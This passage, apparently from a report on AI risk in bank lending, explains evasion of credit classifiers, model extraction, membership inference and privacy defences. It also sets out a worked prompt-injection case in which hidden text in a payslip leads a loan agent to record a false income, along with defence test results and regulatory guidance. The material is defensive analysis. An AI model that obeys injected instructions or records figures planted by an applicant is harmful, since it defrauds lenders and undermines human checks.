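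Cartella and colleagues tested an unnamed fraud detection system in real use. They altered 44 fraudulent transactions to fool a substitute model and submitted them to the real system. It gave 35 of them a lower risk score than the originals but automatically accepted only 6. Even for this result, they assumed that the attacker had the training data.

Several later studies used public records from Lending Club, a US company that arranged loans between individuals. *TabularBench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) compared five types of neural network whose accuracy on unaltered loans was between 66 and 70 percent. Under attack, one network's accuracy fell to zero, while another's fell only to 54 percent. The network that held up best was slightly less accurate than the others on unaltered loans, so a bank that chose by ordinary accuracy would not have picked it.

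How vulnerable a model appears can depend as much on the test method as on the model. In *FraudBench*, Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026) attacked a neural network trained on Lending Club loans, ignoring the rules that make a loan record valid, and then discarded the invalid records. On average, about four successful alterations remained. When the attack instead recalculated the instalment after every step and changed only the fields that borrowers control, it produced 2,832 successful alterations, roughly a tenth of the loans in the test. That count includes loans that the attack pushed from approval to refusal, which no borrower would want.

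Repairing invalid records let an attack on a set of online card payments succeed 94 times, but restricting it to fields that a fraudster controls reduced this to 4. Much of the useful information was in fields the fraudster couldn't change. A builder can therefore make evasion harder by relying less on what applicants report about themselves, although this may disadvantage people with short credit histories.

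In *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring*, Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues (2026) found a smaller effect using about 396,000 Lending Club loans. Their main attacks changed income, the ratio of debt to income, and two measures of credit card borrowing. ROC AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen repaid loan above a randomly chosen default, fell from about 0.90 to between 0.86 and 0.88. The share of defaults caught fell further. It dropped from 76 percent to between 56 and 65 percent for a logistic model, and a transformer, a more complex neural network, caught as little as 51 percent.

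It is hard to estimate losses from these figures. The attacks could raise an applicant's income without lowering her debt-to-income ratio, and they carried no greater penalty for big changes than for small ones. Niewzwaag and colleagues concede that their attacks don't fully reflect borrowers' incentives or lenders' checks.

### Defending against evasion

Adversarial training, which adds altered records with their correct labels to the training data, is the most studied defence. In the study by Niewzwaag and colleagues, a transformer trained and tested on the same attack caught 94 percent of defaults, compared with 76 percent for an ordinary model when nobody was attacking. A bank should be suspicious of this result, because the attack moved fields by a fixed amount and the model had learned to recognise the shift as a sign of default. Changes made by real applicants wouldn't be so regular.

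The same transformer caught 65 percent of defaults when the attack made the smallest change needed to get past the model. Training on a mixture of attacks raised the share caught to 76 percent. The defence also doesn't help every model. In tests by Simonetto and colleagues, it raised one network's accuracy under attack from 8 to 70 percent and lowered another's from 54 to 12 percent.

Zeng and colleagues also tried cutting extreme values back to a normal range, but this did not reliably protect the model. An applicant who needs a change of only 0.2 of a percentage point has no reason to enter extreme values.

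A bank can also check the facts outside the model, as Niewzwaag and colleagues recommend. Once it has verified an applicant's income with her employer, she can't gain by overstating it, whatever the model's weaknesses. Checking every field for every applicant would be expensive, so a bank could concentrate on cases where less favourable values in the unverified fields would reverse the decision.

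### Gaming a score or deserving it

Repaying €2,500 and renaming the loan's purpose each bring the applicant's predicted risk of default below 5 percent. If debt contributes to default, only the repayment also makes her more likely to repay the new loan. In that case the repayment isn't evasion, even if she made it only to improve her score, because the better score reflects lower risk.

Accurate information can still give the model a poor picture of a borrower. She may really intend to improve her home, so that the more favourable purpose is true but reveals little about her. She could also borrow €2,500 from her brother to repay the bank debt. The bureau would then correctly report less debt, although she owes as much as before. The model would receive the same record if she had used her savings.

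A cluster of applications with estimated default risks just below the approval threshold may be the bank's first sign that borrowers are manipulating the model. But people who have really reduced their debts would also stop once they qualified. Later defaults are better evidence, although the bank sees them only after it has made the loans. Of 1,000 borrowers approved at an estimated risk of 4.9 percent, about 49 should default. If 75 do, chance is a poor explanation. A recession would raise defaults among safer borrowers too, so the bank should compare them with the borrowers near the threshold.

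### Copying a model from its answers

Finding the cheapest change is much easier with a copy of the model. A logistic model with 20 features has 20 weights and one constant, *b*:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=b+w_1x_1+w_2x_2+\dots+w_{20}x_{20}$$

If the model returns exact probabilities, each answer gives one linear equation in 21 unknowns, so 21 suitably chosen queries determine them all. A simple way is to submit one application and then 20 more, each with a different single field changed. If an extra €1,000 of debt raises the risk from 5.2 to 5.2995 percent, the log-odds rise by 0.02, which is the weight on €1,000 of debt. A copy built from these 21 answers gives the same result as the original for every possible applicant.

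Real applications can serve as the queries, since 21 of them usually differ enough for the equations to have a single solution. A bank that buys such a score from a vendor could copy the model using the applications it processes in an ordinary morning, as long as it knows the value of every feature. If the vendor adds bureau data that the bank doesn't see, the equations contain more unknowns.

An applicant needs even fewer answers from the model. If she controls 6 of the 20 fields, everything else in her case adds up to one constant, so 7 exact answers are enough for her to find the easiest change that would get her approved. She is unlikely to get those answers from a loan officer, but she might get them from an online calculator that shows her chance of approval.

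A copy of a model doesn't have to be perfect to be useful. *BarkBeetle* (2025), a paper on stealing decision trees, distinguishes copies that behave identically or nearly so, copies that closely imitate the original, and copies that only match or exceed its accuracy. A competing lender might be satisfied with equal accuracy, but someone planning evasion needs the copy to agree with the original near the decision threshold, including where the original is wrong.

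### What rounding, labels and limits change

Rounding a model's answers removes less information than it seems to, because an attacker can compare inputs that are further apart. If the model reports risk to one decimal place, adding €1,000 of debt might raise the answer from 5.2 to 5.3 percent. The true weight could then be anything from zero to about twice the attacker's estimate. If the attacker adds €50,000 instead, the answer rises to 13.0 percent, and rounding causes an error of at most about 1.5 percent in the estimated weight.

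If the model returns only "approve" or "refuse", the attacker can search for the point where the answer changes. He tries a debt halfway between an amount the model approves and one it refuses, keeps the half that contains the change, and repeats. Fourteen queries narrow a €100,000 range to less than €10. For the logistic model, 20 such points in suitably different places determine the boundary between approval and refusal, so about 280 queries are enough. The attacker still doesn't know the exact probabilities, but he doesn't need them for evasion.

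With a limit of 20 queries a day, the exact-probability attack would still finish on the second morning. Limiting each person to one application a month would be much more effective against a lone applicant, but not against a broker who submits real applications for hundreds of clients and learns which ones succeed.

Complex models generally take more queries to copy, unless the operator also explains the model's answers. Some explanations give the gradient, which is how steeply the output changes with each field. *SoK: Privacy Attacks on Machine Learning via Explainable AI* (2026), a survey, notes that one such explanation reveals all the weights of a linear model. SHAP and LIME, two common explanation methods, estimate how much each field contributed to a result. *Cutpurse* (2026), which studies extraction with these explanations, points out that they lack the gradient's directional information.

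When a lender tells a refused applicant the smallest change that would have got her approved, it reveals a point on the model's boundary between approval and refusal. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (2025) uses such answers to copy decision trees and random forests, and tests the method on data including credit card defaults and German loans. *Cutpurse* describes the resulting copies as functionally exact. The survey reports that, in one study, adding privacy protection to these suggestions made them less useful to an attacker. Such protection might also make the advice less precise for honest applicants.

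The operator can also look for unusual patterns. *Cutpurse* mentions PRADA, a method that does this for attacks on neural networks. Such software might flag a user who changes one field at a time, but there would be little to flag in 21 ordinary applications. Once the attacker has his copy, his tests on it do not appear in the operator's logs.

### Finding a past borrower

Membership inference works because models often fit their training records more closely than new ones. The attacker submits a person's record and checks how much probability the model assigns to the loan's actual outcome. An unusually high probability suggests that the record was in the training data.

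The Luxembourg overdraft model illustrates how well this attack might work, although Ghamizi and colleagues didn't test it. The model was correct on about 99 percent of its training requests and 80 percent of new ones. An attacker who knew the true outcomes could guess that a request was in the training data if the model was right about it, and new if the model was wrong. With equal numbers of training and new requests, these guesses would be correct about 59.5 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for random guessing.

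The attacker would do worse in a realistic search. If 100 people out of 10,000 were in the training data, he would flag 99 of them and 7,920 of the others, so only about one flag in 81 would be correct. Attackers can do better if they see the model's predicted probabilities, or if they train imitation models with and without a person's record and compare the results. *Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* used such imitations, called shadow models.

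An attacker who correctly guesses that a person's record was in the training data may learn more than that she borrowed from the bank, depending on how the bank chose the records. If the model was trained entirely on customers who had fallen behind on their payments, the attacker also learns that she fell behind. The attacker must already know much of her record, which rules out most strangers, but a former husband or business partner might know enough.

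The builder can reduce the risk by stopping training before the model fits old records too closely. Differential privacy gives a stronger guarantee by adding random noise during training. For any two datasets *D* and *D′* that differ in one person's record, and any set *S* of possible models, the training procedure *M* must satisfy

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[M(D')\in S]$$

Under differential privacy with ε = 1, an attack that wrongly flags 1 percent of people outside the training data can correctly flag at most 2.7 percent of the people in it. With ε = 5, that limit rises to almost all of them, so a vendor's claim to use differential privacy means little unless the vendor also gives ε. The added noise also tends to make the model less accurate, especially for small groups of borrowers.

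### What an outside operator sees

Applicants may not know that a hosting vendor exists, let alone that it sees their details. The vendor also learns about the bank's business, such as a sudden rise in applications from farmers, which would interest a rival lender.

As with training records, the bank can leave out details such as names, but a postcode, income and date of birth together may still identify a person. The bank can use a contract, protected hardware or encryption to protect the remaining details.

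A contract can limit what the vendor does with the inputs, how long it keeps them and who may see them. It is the cheapest option and works with any model. But it doesn't physically stop anyone from copying an application, and the bank probably won't notice if someone does.

**Protected hardware** keeps data encrypted in memory while the processor works on it, so the vendor's staff can't simply read it. Before sending any data, the bank asks the processor for a signed hash of the loaded program and compares it with the hash of the version the bank approved. Cloud companies rent out such machines, and the slowdown for a small credit model is usually modest. The bank still has to trust the chip's manufacturer and check that the approved program doesn't send the inputs elsewhere. Researchers with physical access to the machine have repeatedly broken such protections, and a vendor that runs its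 own servers has the same access.

**Homomorphic encryption** lets the vendor compute on inputs it can't read. The bank encrypts an application, the vendor calculates an encrypted score, and only the bank can decrypt it. A logistic model suits this method well because the vendor only has to multiply and add, and the bank can convert the decrypted total into a probability.

The extra data and computing time that encryption requires depend heavily on the model and on how many applications the bank sends at once. An application with twenty numbers normally takes up 160 bytes. Encrypted with typical settings for CKKS, a common scheme for approximate arithmetic, it becomes a message of about 400 kilobytes, or 2,500 times as large. But that message has room for 4,096 numbers, so 204 applications can share it, at about 2 kilobytes each. Decision trees are much slower to run on encrypted data because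 they compare values at every step, and comparing encrypted numbers is difficult.

Encrypting the inputs also weakens the vendor's defence against extraction. The vendor can count the bank's queries but can't see whether they form a suspicious pattern. In the logistic example, the bank decrypts nearly exact log-odds, so 21 answers are again enough to make a close copy. Protected hardware avoids part of this problem, because an approved program can check for suspicious queries without showing the applications to the vendor's staff.

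### Who holds the logs and controls

The party that first sees signs of an attack often can't stop it. The table shows the usual situation when the bank, the builder and the operator are separate organisations.

| Attack | Who holds the evidence | Who can respond |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Operator: inputs and scores. Bank: application documents and later defaults | Bank: verify fields, review cases by hand. Builder: change features, retrain |
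| Model extraction | Operator: queries from each account. Bank: which employee or customer was behind them | Operator: reduce detail in the answers, limit or suspend access. Builder: redesign explanations |
| Membership inference | Operator: queries, though one may be enough. Builder and data provider: who was in the training data | Builder: retrain with less overfitting or with differential privacy. Operator: return less detail |
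| Misuse of inputs by the operator | Operator: access logs. Bank: a record of what it sent | Bank: send less, require hardware protection or encryption, stop sending |

The bank is least able to investigate when the operator misuses the bank's inputs, because the operator holds the main evidence. To investigate evasion, the bank needs its own copy of each input, score and model version. If it keeps only the decisions, it can't later compare what an applicant declared with what the model received.

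The Global Risk Institute's *Adversarial Machine Learning: Risks and Opportunities for Financial Institutions* cites an earlier Microsoft survey in which 25 of 28 firms had no protection against attacks on their machine learning systems. One bank said it wanted to protect the client and employee information in its models but had no plan to do it.

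## What changes when the bank uses a supplier's language model or agent?

The loan classifier takes a fixed list of numbers and categories, so an applicant can influence it only through the values in those fields. A language model reads free text and may treat any part of it as an instruction. If a bank uses one to read payslips and employers' letters, whoever wrote those documents can try to control the model by putting instructions in them.

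The roles also overlap more. The supplier trains the base model and often operates it. The bank writes the instructions that accompany each application and chooses which documents the model may search. To build an agent, the bank also connects the model to tools, which are programs it can call, for example to look up a customer or send a payment. These choices make the bank a builder even if it never changes the model's weights. The agent does some of a system user's work, such as submitting applications to the loan classifier. The applicant remains the assessed party, but her documents reach the model together with the bank's instructions.

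*MortarBench* (Toles, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that firms have begun using mortgage loan agents alongside loan officers. In its tests on synthetic financial records, no closed commercial model scored above 80.8 percent on F1, a measure that falls with both missed cases and false alarms. The tests involved no attacks, and if an agent makes that many mistakes without being attacked, a manipulated decision is hard to tell from an ordinary mistake.

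### A payslip with a message for the model

The applicant at 5.2 percent, just above the bank's threshold, uploads a PDF payslip that shows her true income. It also contains a message to the model, in white text on a white background, that the bank has already confirmed an income €200 a month higher. Unlike poisoning, this attack requires no access to anyone's training data.

The bank's software extracts the text from the PDF, including the hidden part, and joins it to the bank's instructions in one long sequence, which it sends to the model. The software can label the parts, but the labels don't guarantee that the model will treat them differently. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) compares this with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into an ordinary form. Programmers stopped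 that attack by fixing the structure of each command before inserting the user's data. This works because database commands have a strict grammar, which ordinary language lacks.

The model then chooses which of two income figures to record, and the hidden text steers it toward the higher one. It may also write a note saying that the bank has confirmed the income, which would look normal in the file.

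Finally, the model requests a call to the tool that records the income, and the bank's software carries out the request with the bank's credentials. The log shows a routine entry by an authorised agent. The loan classifier works correctly, but its input includes the false figure. It returns a risk of 4.91 percent, and the bank approves the loan.

A bank would normally catch an overstated income by checking payslips, so the hidden text attacks that check. The visible payslip is genuine, and an employee who opened it would see the correct income. But the employee has no reason to open it if the agent has taken over that task. The applicant may not know about the text, because a broker who prepares her documents could add it to every client's file.

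*PhantomLint* (2025), which presents a way to detect hidden prompts, found them in many real CVs. Almost all of these prompts were instructions for the model to recommend the candidate, but their presence doesn't show that they worked.

### The permissions limit the damage

The same hidden text can do very different amounts of harm, depending on what the bank allows the agent to do.

| What the agent may do | What hidden text could cause | What would limit the damage |
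|---|---|---|
| Summarise documents for a loan officer | A misleading summary | The officer reads the original |
| Record values from documents | A false income in the classifier's input | A comparison with payments into the applicant's account |
| Look up customers | Disclosure of another borrower's details | Access to this applicant's records only |
| Approve loans | A loan that breaks the bank's rules | Ordinary software that checks the rules before approval |
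| Pay out loans | Money sent to a stranger | A check that the account belongs to the borrower |

Limiting how much the agent can approve also caps the bank's loss, however often attacks succeed. If the agent can approve loans of up to €5,000 and no more than 20 a day, and the bank would notice a problem within five days, the bank can lose at most €5,000 × 20 × 5 = €500,000. The software that enforces the limits has to be outside the model, where the text the model reads can't affect it.

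*Bounded Agents* (2026) tested such limits by assuming that the attacker fully controlled the model. It forced the attacker's action into the agent's work in 609 combinations of task and attack, 144 of them in banking. With permission checks in place, 18 attacks still succeeded. In four of them, the rules had no entry for a particular combination of actions. A bank could make the same mistake by letting an agent read customer records and send emails without considering that it could do one after the other.

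The design of an agent's tools also affects security. *FinVault* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a set of simulated financial workplaces, includes a payment tool with a setting that overrides a sanctions warning. If a bank lets an agent use such a setting, anyone who can persuade the model can override the warning.

### Tests on financial tasks

Yang and colleagues ran 856 attacks on agents built from ten language models. The average success rate ranged from 6.7 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 50 percent for Qwen3-Max. Each weakness faced eight kinds of attack, and even with Claude Haiku 4.5, at least one kind worked against 26 percent of the weaknesses. All ten models now have newer competitors. The attacks came as messages from a user, so the results apply more directly to a chatbot or a dishonest employee than to an attack hidden in a document such as a payslip.

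In one case, an attacker posing as a colleague asked the agent to approve a loan of 1.5 million yuan to someone earning 15,000 a month. The agent refused because the bank's limit was 15 times monthly income. In another, an attacker persuaded an agent to split a large remittance into ten parts, which can evade reporting rules, by presenting the request as a system test. Yang and colleagues suggest that clear numerical rules make lending harder to attack. But a bank can enforce such rules in ordinary software instead of relying on the model to follow them.

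They also tested three guard models, which are separate language models that screen messages for attacks. The best one caught 61 percent of attacks but also flagged 30 percent of legitimate requests. If 10 of 1,000 applications contained an attack, it would flag about 300 applications, and only about 6 of those would be real attacks. Staff who saw this many false alarms every day would probably stop taking the warnings seriously.

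The closest test to the payslip case comes from hiring. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, placed instructions at the top, middle or end of résumés and had four models screen the résumés. Their defences included a warning to treat the résumé as content and "spotlighting", which replaces the spaces in untrusted text with a marker so the model can tell that text from instructions.

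Other studies tested defences on simulated banking tasks. Narisetty and colleagues used Progent, software that checks each requested action against permission rules. *aiAuthZ* (2026) compared spotlighting with a list of known payees. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) scanned each action's result for suspicious text before the model read it.

| Test | Defence | Attack success without it | Attack success with it |
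|---|---|---|---|
| Roy and colleagues | Warnings and separated résumé text | About 96% | Below 6% |
| Narisetty and colleagues | Permission rules outside the model | 19.0% | 1.9%, or 3.7% when the attack targeted the defence |
| *aiAuthZ* | Spotlighting | 0 of 20 | Up to 2 of 20 |
| *aiAuthZ* | List of known payees | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| *Where Agent Defenses Fail* | Scanning results after each action | 4 of 6 | 4 of 6 |

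The scanner failed because it read the confirmation of a transfer only after the money had gone. The payee list blocked seven payments that the models attempted. It would suit a bank's payments to its own suppliers better than loan payouts, because most borrowers' accounts are not yet on the list.

Spotlighting had mixed results. In the résumé test, one of the four models kept following hidden instructions despite spotlighting, while another ignored them after a simple warning. A bank therefore can't assume that a defence that worked with one supplier's model will work with another's. A defence may also help against some attacks but not others. *FinHarness* (2026) tested a defence for finance agents and found that the attack success rate fell by 25 percentage points for fabricated documents but rose by 16.7 points for direct injection.

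Permission rules look more dependable, though the evidence for the 1.9 percent figure is thin. The agent used a small, weak model that completed only about a third of the banking tasks under attack, with or without the rules. The researchers work for a company that sells agent security tools. The defence also needed about 15 times as many model calls per task. *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (2025) supports the general approach, reporting that restricting a banking agent's tools cut attack success to near zero. A detector did the same but made the agent much less useful. *APort Vault* (2026), a test of simulated bank payments, attributes its own result of zero to correctly configured rules, and a real bank might not configure them correctly.

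Even perfect permission rules wouldn't stop the payslip attack if the agent is supposed to record incomes, because recording a plausible number is a permitted action. Narisetty and colleagues make a similar point about misleading summaries, which involve no forbidden action.

A human reviewer helps only if she looks at the evidence. In the résumé study, attacks reversed 93 decisions, and each reversal came with a new problem in the model's justification, such as listing a missing qualification as present. A loan officer who read only the agent's reasons could find them convincing.

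Staff can also misuse an agent. Without explicit permission rules, the résumé models followed 65 percent of requests from users who had no authority to waive a requirement. Telling the models who could do what reduced this to 6 percent, and to about 1 percent when the user's text was also marked. A bank has the same problem when a manager may waive a lending rule and a loan officer may not, because both would type the same request.

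### Attackers who can practise

Most of these tests used a fixed set of attacks, but a real attacker can revise a failed attempt. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) gave 16 cooperating agents up to 320 attempts at each of 100 tasks. The most robust model they tested, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, resisted the first 150 attempts in 87 percent of tasks and all 320 in 66 percent. Three openly available models resisted in only 1 percent of tasks.

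The Google DeepMind researchers had switched off the Gemini models' external defences for the main test. In a smaller test with those defences on, the attack succeeded against an older Gemini model in 6 of 80 tasks within 25 attempts. The attacker's goals in the main test were also harmless actions unrelated to the user's request. A model might be less likely to send money to a stranger than to take such actions, but adding €200 to an income also looks harmless.

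A loan applicant can't test an attack by uploading 320 payslips to the bank without attracting attention. But if the bank uses a model that the supplier also sells to the public, she can practise on it from her own account. An attack that works there might still fail at the bank, because she wouldn't know what instructions the bank has given the model.

A low success rate per attempt can therefore understate the risk from an attacker who can try many times. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 8,648 of 272,000 attempts succeeded, about 3 percent. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest rate, at 0.5 percent. But Narisetty and colleagues cite a separate test on coding tasks in which attacks on the same model succeeded 4.7 percent of the time with one attempt and 63 percent with a hundred. A bank can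 at least limit repeated attempts, for example by having a person review an applicant's third version of the same payslip.

### When the supplier changes the model

A bank that validates an agent may be running it on a different model a few months later. Suppliers update hosted models, sometimes under the same name, and eventually withdraw old ones. They may also route some requests to another model, perhaps to save money or because a request triggered a safety filter. The bank's software still receives answers in the usual format, so it may keep working when the model changes.

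Many suppliers let customers request a particular dated version of a model, a practice called version pinning. This usually fixes the weights, but the supplier may still change its filters or the instructions it adds to each request. Pinning also ends when the supplier retires the version, so the bank can predict when the model will change but can't keep it permanently.

Staying on an old model version can leave a bank more vulnerable to attack. In tests by Kurakin and colleagues, Gemini 3.6 Flash resisted 150 attempts in 3 percent of tasks, while Gemini 3.7 Flash did so in 31 percent. A bank that stayed on the older version would have missed that improvement. A bank using the newer version would lose most of it if the supplier routed requests to the older one without telling the bank.

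Before switching versions, the bank can run a regression test, putting the same cases through both versions and comparing the results. Suppose the new version changes 40 decisions out of 1,000, 30 towards approval and 10 towards refusal. The approval rate rises by only 2 percentage points, but if changes in either direction were equally likely, 30 or more of the 40 would favour approval only about once in 900 tests. The new version is therefore almost certainly more lenient. Language models can also answer the same question differently on different days, so the bank should run the old version twice, before the supplier withdraws it, to see how many decisions change by chance.

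Rare failures are harder to detect. If the success rate of hidden instructions rose from 1 to 3 percent, a test with 100 doctored payslips would still show at most one success about 19 percent of the time. The attacks in the test also go out of date. Gemini 4 Argon resisted all 150 attempts in every task when an older model devised the attacks, but in 87 percent of tasks when Argon devised them. The bank's agent can therefore become easier to attack even if the supplier changes nothing.

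The bank also needs to test its own changes. Roy and colleagues argue that an assessment applies only to the configuration tested, because changing the prompts, screening rules or permissions can alter behaviour as much as changing the model.

### AI inside software the bank already has

A bank can start using a language model without deciding to buy one, because vendors add AI functions to email, document storage and loan administration software through ordinary updates. Suppose an update adds summaries to the program that displays applicants' documents. The bank still uses its conventional loan classifier, but hidden text in a payslip can now influence the summary a loan officer reads when reviewing a borderline case.

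When a supplier adds an AI function to software the bank approved years earlier, the bank's validation team may never hear of it, because nobody registered a new model. The language model may come from a fourth party, meaning a company that supplies the bank's supplier. The function may also work with an employee's permissions, which would let it search every file the employee can open. The bank can require suppliers to give notice of new AI functions, keep those functions switched off until someone has assessed them, and check the settings after each update.

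### What each side can control

When the supplier hosts the model and the bank connects it to its own systems, neither can apply all the controls.

| Problem | What only the supplier can do | What only the bank can do |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions | Train the hosted model to resist them | Choose which documents the model reads, and verify the facts elsewhere |
| Harmful actions | Correct flaws in the hosted service | Withhold access to bank systems, set limits, require a second approval |
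| Changes to the model | Give notice and keep old versions available | Test each version on the bank's own cases |
| Investigation | Identify the version and filters that handled a request | Match the agent's actions to applications and later defaults |
| Shutdown | Withdraw a faulty model for all customers | Cut off the agent's access and process applications by hand |

If the supplier also runs the agent's tools, it holds credentials for the bank's systems. The bank should then enforce its limits on the agent within those systems, so that a fault at the supplier can't remove them.

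### What supervisors are asking

Banking supervisors have begun to ask about these controls, according to a Reuters report of 13 October 2026 based on six unnamed sources and published in Khaleej Times as *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026). Two of the sources said that three US regulators (the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation) were asking what limits banks place on agents, how they monitor and approve agents' actions, and whether they can audit agents' decisions. The regulators also want to know how banks stop agents from exceeding their authority, whether people remain involved in key decisions, and how banks can shut the systems down. All three regulators declined to comment.

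Some of these questions had already come up in June, when CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*, also based on unnamed sources, described regulators asking about AI in lending, vendors' subcontractors and "kill switches". In both reports, the sources said regulators were gathering information and not yet telling banks what to do.

In Europe, supervisors' questions cover dependence on suppliers as well as recovery from cyberattacks. One unnamed person told Reuters that supervisors were asking euro zone banks to map their use of AI, including at third-party providers, and to ensure that they could switch systems off and restart them in a controlled way. The person said some firms still had significant gaps. A map that listed only the models a bank had bought would omit AI features added to other software, such as the document viewer's new summaries.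 The bank may be able to switch off the loan agent just by revoking a password, but it then needs enough trained staff to read that day's payslips.

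## Who answers for a supplied model in law and in the contract?

If a supplier's classifier approves loans that a bank should have refused, the bank answers first to its customers and its supervisor, and then tries to recover its losses from the supplier. The rules in the United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom and Japan all start from this position. They differ in whether they also place duties on the supplier, and in how much they leave to a contract that the bank may have had little power to negotiate.

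### Three US documents without binding force

US bank regulators publish guidance to explain what their examiners look for. Guidance isn't law, and in 2026 the regulators stressed this in three documents relevant to supplied models.

On 17 April the OCC and the FDIC joined the Federal Reserve in issuing *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which replaced guidance from 2011. A bank that departs from it won't face supervisory criticism for that alone. However, under a footnote, the agencies can still act on violations of law, and on unsafe or unsound practices that stem from poor management of model risk. The agencies expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

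The guidance defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into estimates. The loan classifier is clearly a model. The rule that approves applicants below 5 percent probably isn't, because the definition excludes simple rule-based software. The guidance also doesn't cover a language model that reads payslips, because the agencies excluded generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". A loan application might pass through the language model, then the classifier, then the rule, and the guidance would cover only the classifier. The agencies leave the choice of controls for the other two to the bank's ordinary risk management.

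The agencies acknowledge that a vendor may withhold a model's code, data or method, but they still expect the bank to have the model validated by its own staff or by outsiders. The OCC announced the guidance in *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin that also withdrew a 1997 guide to examining credit scoring models and said a request for information on banks' use of AI would follow.

The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November with a framework for its examiners on "super intelligence", the term US agencies now use for AI under an executive order. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) notes that the framework creates no new expectations and that the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against it. The framework applies only to banks the OCC supervises, which excludes state-chartered banks.

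The framework's main principle is that controls should match the consequences of a failure rather than the sophistication of the technology. According to Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026), the framework's examples put real-time credit decisions in the highest of four risk tiers and AI-assisted underwriting in the second. National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* lists the use of a third party's model among the factors that examiners may consider. The framework also covers responsibility for errors in a vendor's model, but leaves it to be settled in the contract.

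The third document is a proposal that the three agencies and the National Credit Union Administration issued on 11 September to replace the 2023 guidance on third parties. The 2023 guidance remains in effect until they adopt a final version, according to National Law Review's *Banking Agencies Propose to Replace the 2023 Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026). Newsroom America's *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026) reports that on 13 November the agencies extended the comment deadline from 16 November to 16 December.

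| Document | Force | The loan classifier | A language model that reads payslips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model risk guidance, April 2026 | Final, not enforceable | Covered | Excluded |
| OCC framework, November 2026 | For examiners, no new requirements | Mainly left to the April guidance | Covered, at banks the OCC supervises |
| Third-party proposal, September 2026 | Not final, and would not be enforceable | Covered if an outside firm supplies it | Covered if an outside firm supplies it |

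The 2023 guidance lists 17 considerations for contract negotiations, according to Mondaq's *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updates To Interagency Third-Party Risk Management Guidance*. The proposal instead states that there are no generally expected contract terms, even for higher-risk relationships. Under the proposal, a bank would oversee subcontractors through its main supplier. If the supplier used LiteLLM, for instance, the bank would look at how the supplier manages its software libraries and wouldn't have to examine LiteLLM itself.

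Under the proposal, a supplier relationship would need closer oversight only if a failure could do serious harm and that harm had a "material likelihood" of occurring. A backdoor could cause large losses, but researchers haven't documented one in a financial firm's model, so a bank could reasonably rate the likelihood as low. The bank would then have less reason to run the checks that might find one.

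### The case for flexibility and the gaps it leaves

The agencies argue that banks and examiners had turned the 2023 guidance into a checklist. According to an article in the National Law Review, banks struggled to tell which items applied to the company that processes their transactions and which to the company that maintains their buildings. The agencies also complained that the guidance implied "an impossible goal of risk elimination" and discouraged banks from using newer suppliers (Mondaq, 2026). Under the proposal, examiners would give due consideration to a bank's reasonable judgment about its own risks.

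This argument makes sense for a bank with hundreds of suppliers, because staff who complete long questionnaires about low-risk vendors have less time for the loan classifier. The industry had also asked for changes. ICBA's *Financial Services Industry Outlines Proposed Third-Party Risk Management Reforms* (2026) announced a report that four trade groups released in May, after a roundtable that included technology suppliers.

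Critics object that the agencies have removed rules without replacing them. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026), an opinion article in American Banker, accepts that the 2011 guidance didn't suit language models. But it warns that examiners will still ask how a bank tests and challenges these models, and that banks will have to work out the answers alone. The OCC's November framework has since given banks a better idea of what examiners will ask, but no other agency has published one.

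According to the article, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that the 2011 guidance was legally a rule despite its label. Banks therefore have some reason to doubt that examiners will treat the 2026 guidance as optional. But the 2026 guidance is much more explicit about its status, which makes it harder for examiners to enforce it informally.

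Neither the guidance nor the proposal reduces what a bank is liable for. In a formal comment, the National Community Reinvestment Coalition (NCRC, 2024), a network of community groups, urged the agencies to keep their warning that banks are ultimately responsible for legal compliance in their partnerships with technology firms. The proposal retains that principle. Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026) concludes that banks would remain liable for what their suppliers do when performing regulated banking activities.

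A large bank with its own lawyers and model specialists can make good use of the added freedom. A small bank might miss the old list, which let it tell a supplier that the regulator expected a certain clause. If the agencies finalise the proposal, the supplier can reply that they expect no particular clause.

### The EU's two sets of rules

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, gives the supplier its own legal duties. It distinguishes the provider of an AI system from the deployer. A provider develops a system, or has one developed, and sells it or puts it into use under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority.

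If the outside firm sells a standard loan classifier under its own brand, the firm is the provider and the bank is the deployer. But if the bank commissions a classifier and puts it into use under its own name, the bank can be the provider even though it wrote none of the code. The contract should specify whose name the system carries, because most of the duties depend on it.

The heaviest duties apply to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. These include systems used to assess individuals' creditworthiness, but not those used to detect financial fraud or assess companies. A provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, control the quality of the training data, document the design and correct faults. A deployer must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, keep logs and tell applicants that it uses the system in decisions about them.

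A bank that starts as a deployer can become the provider of a high-risk system in three ways.

- It puts its own name on the system.
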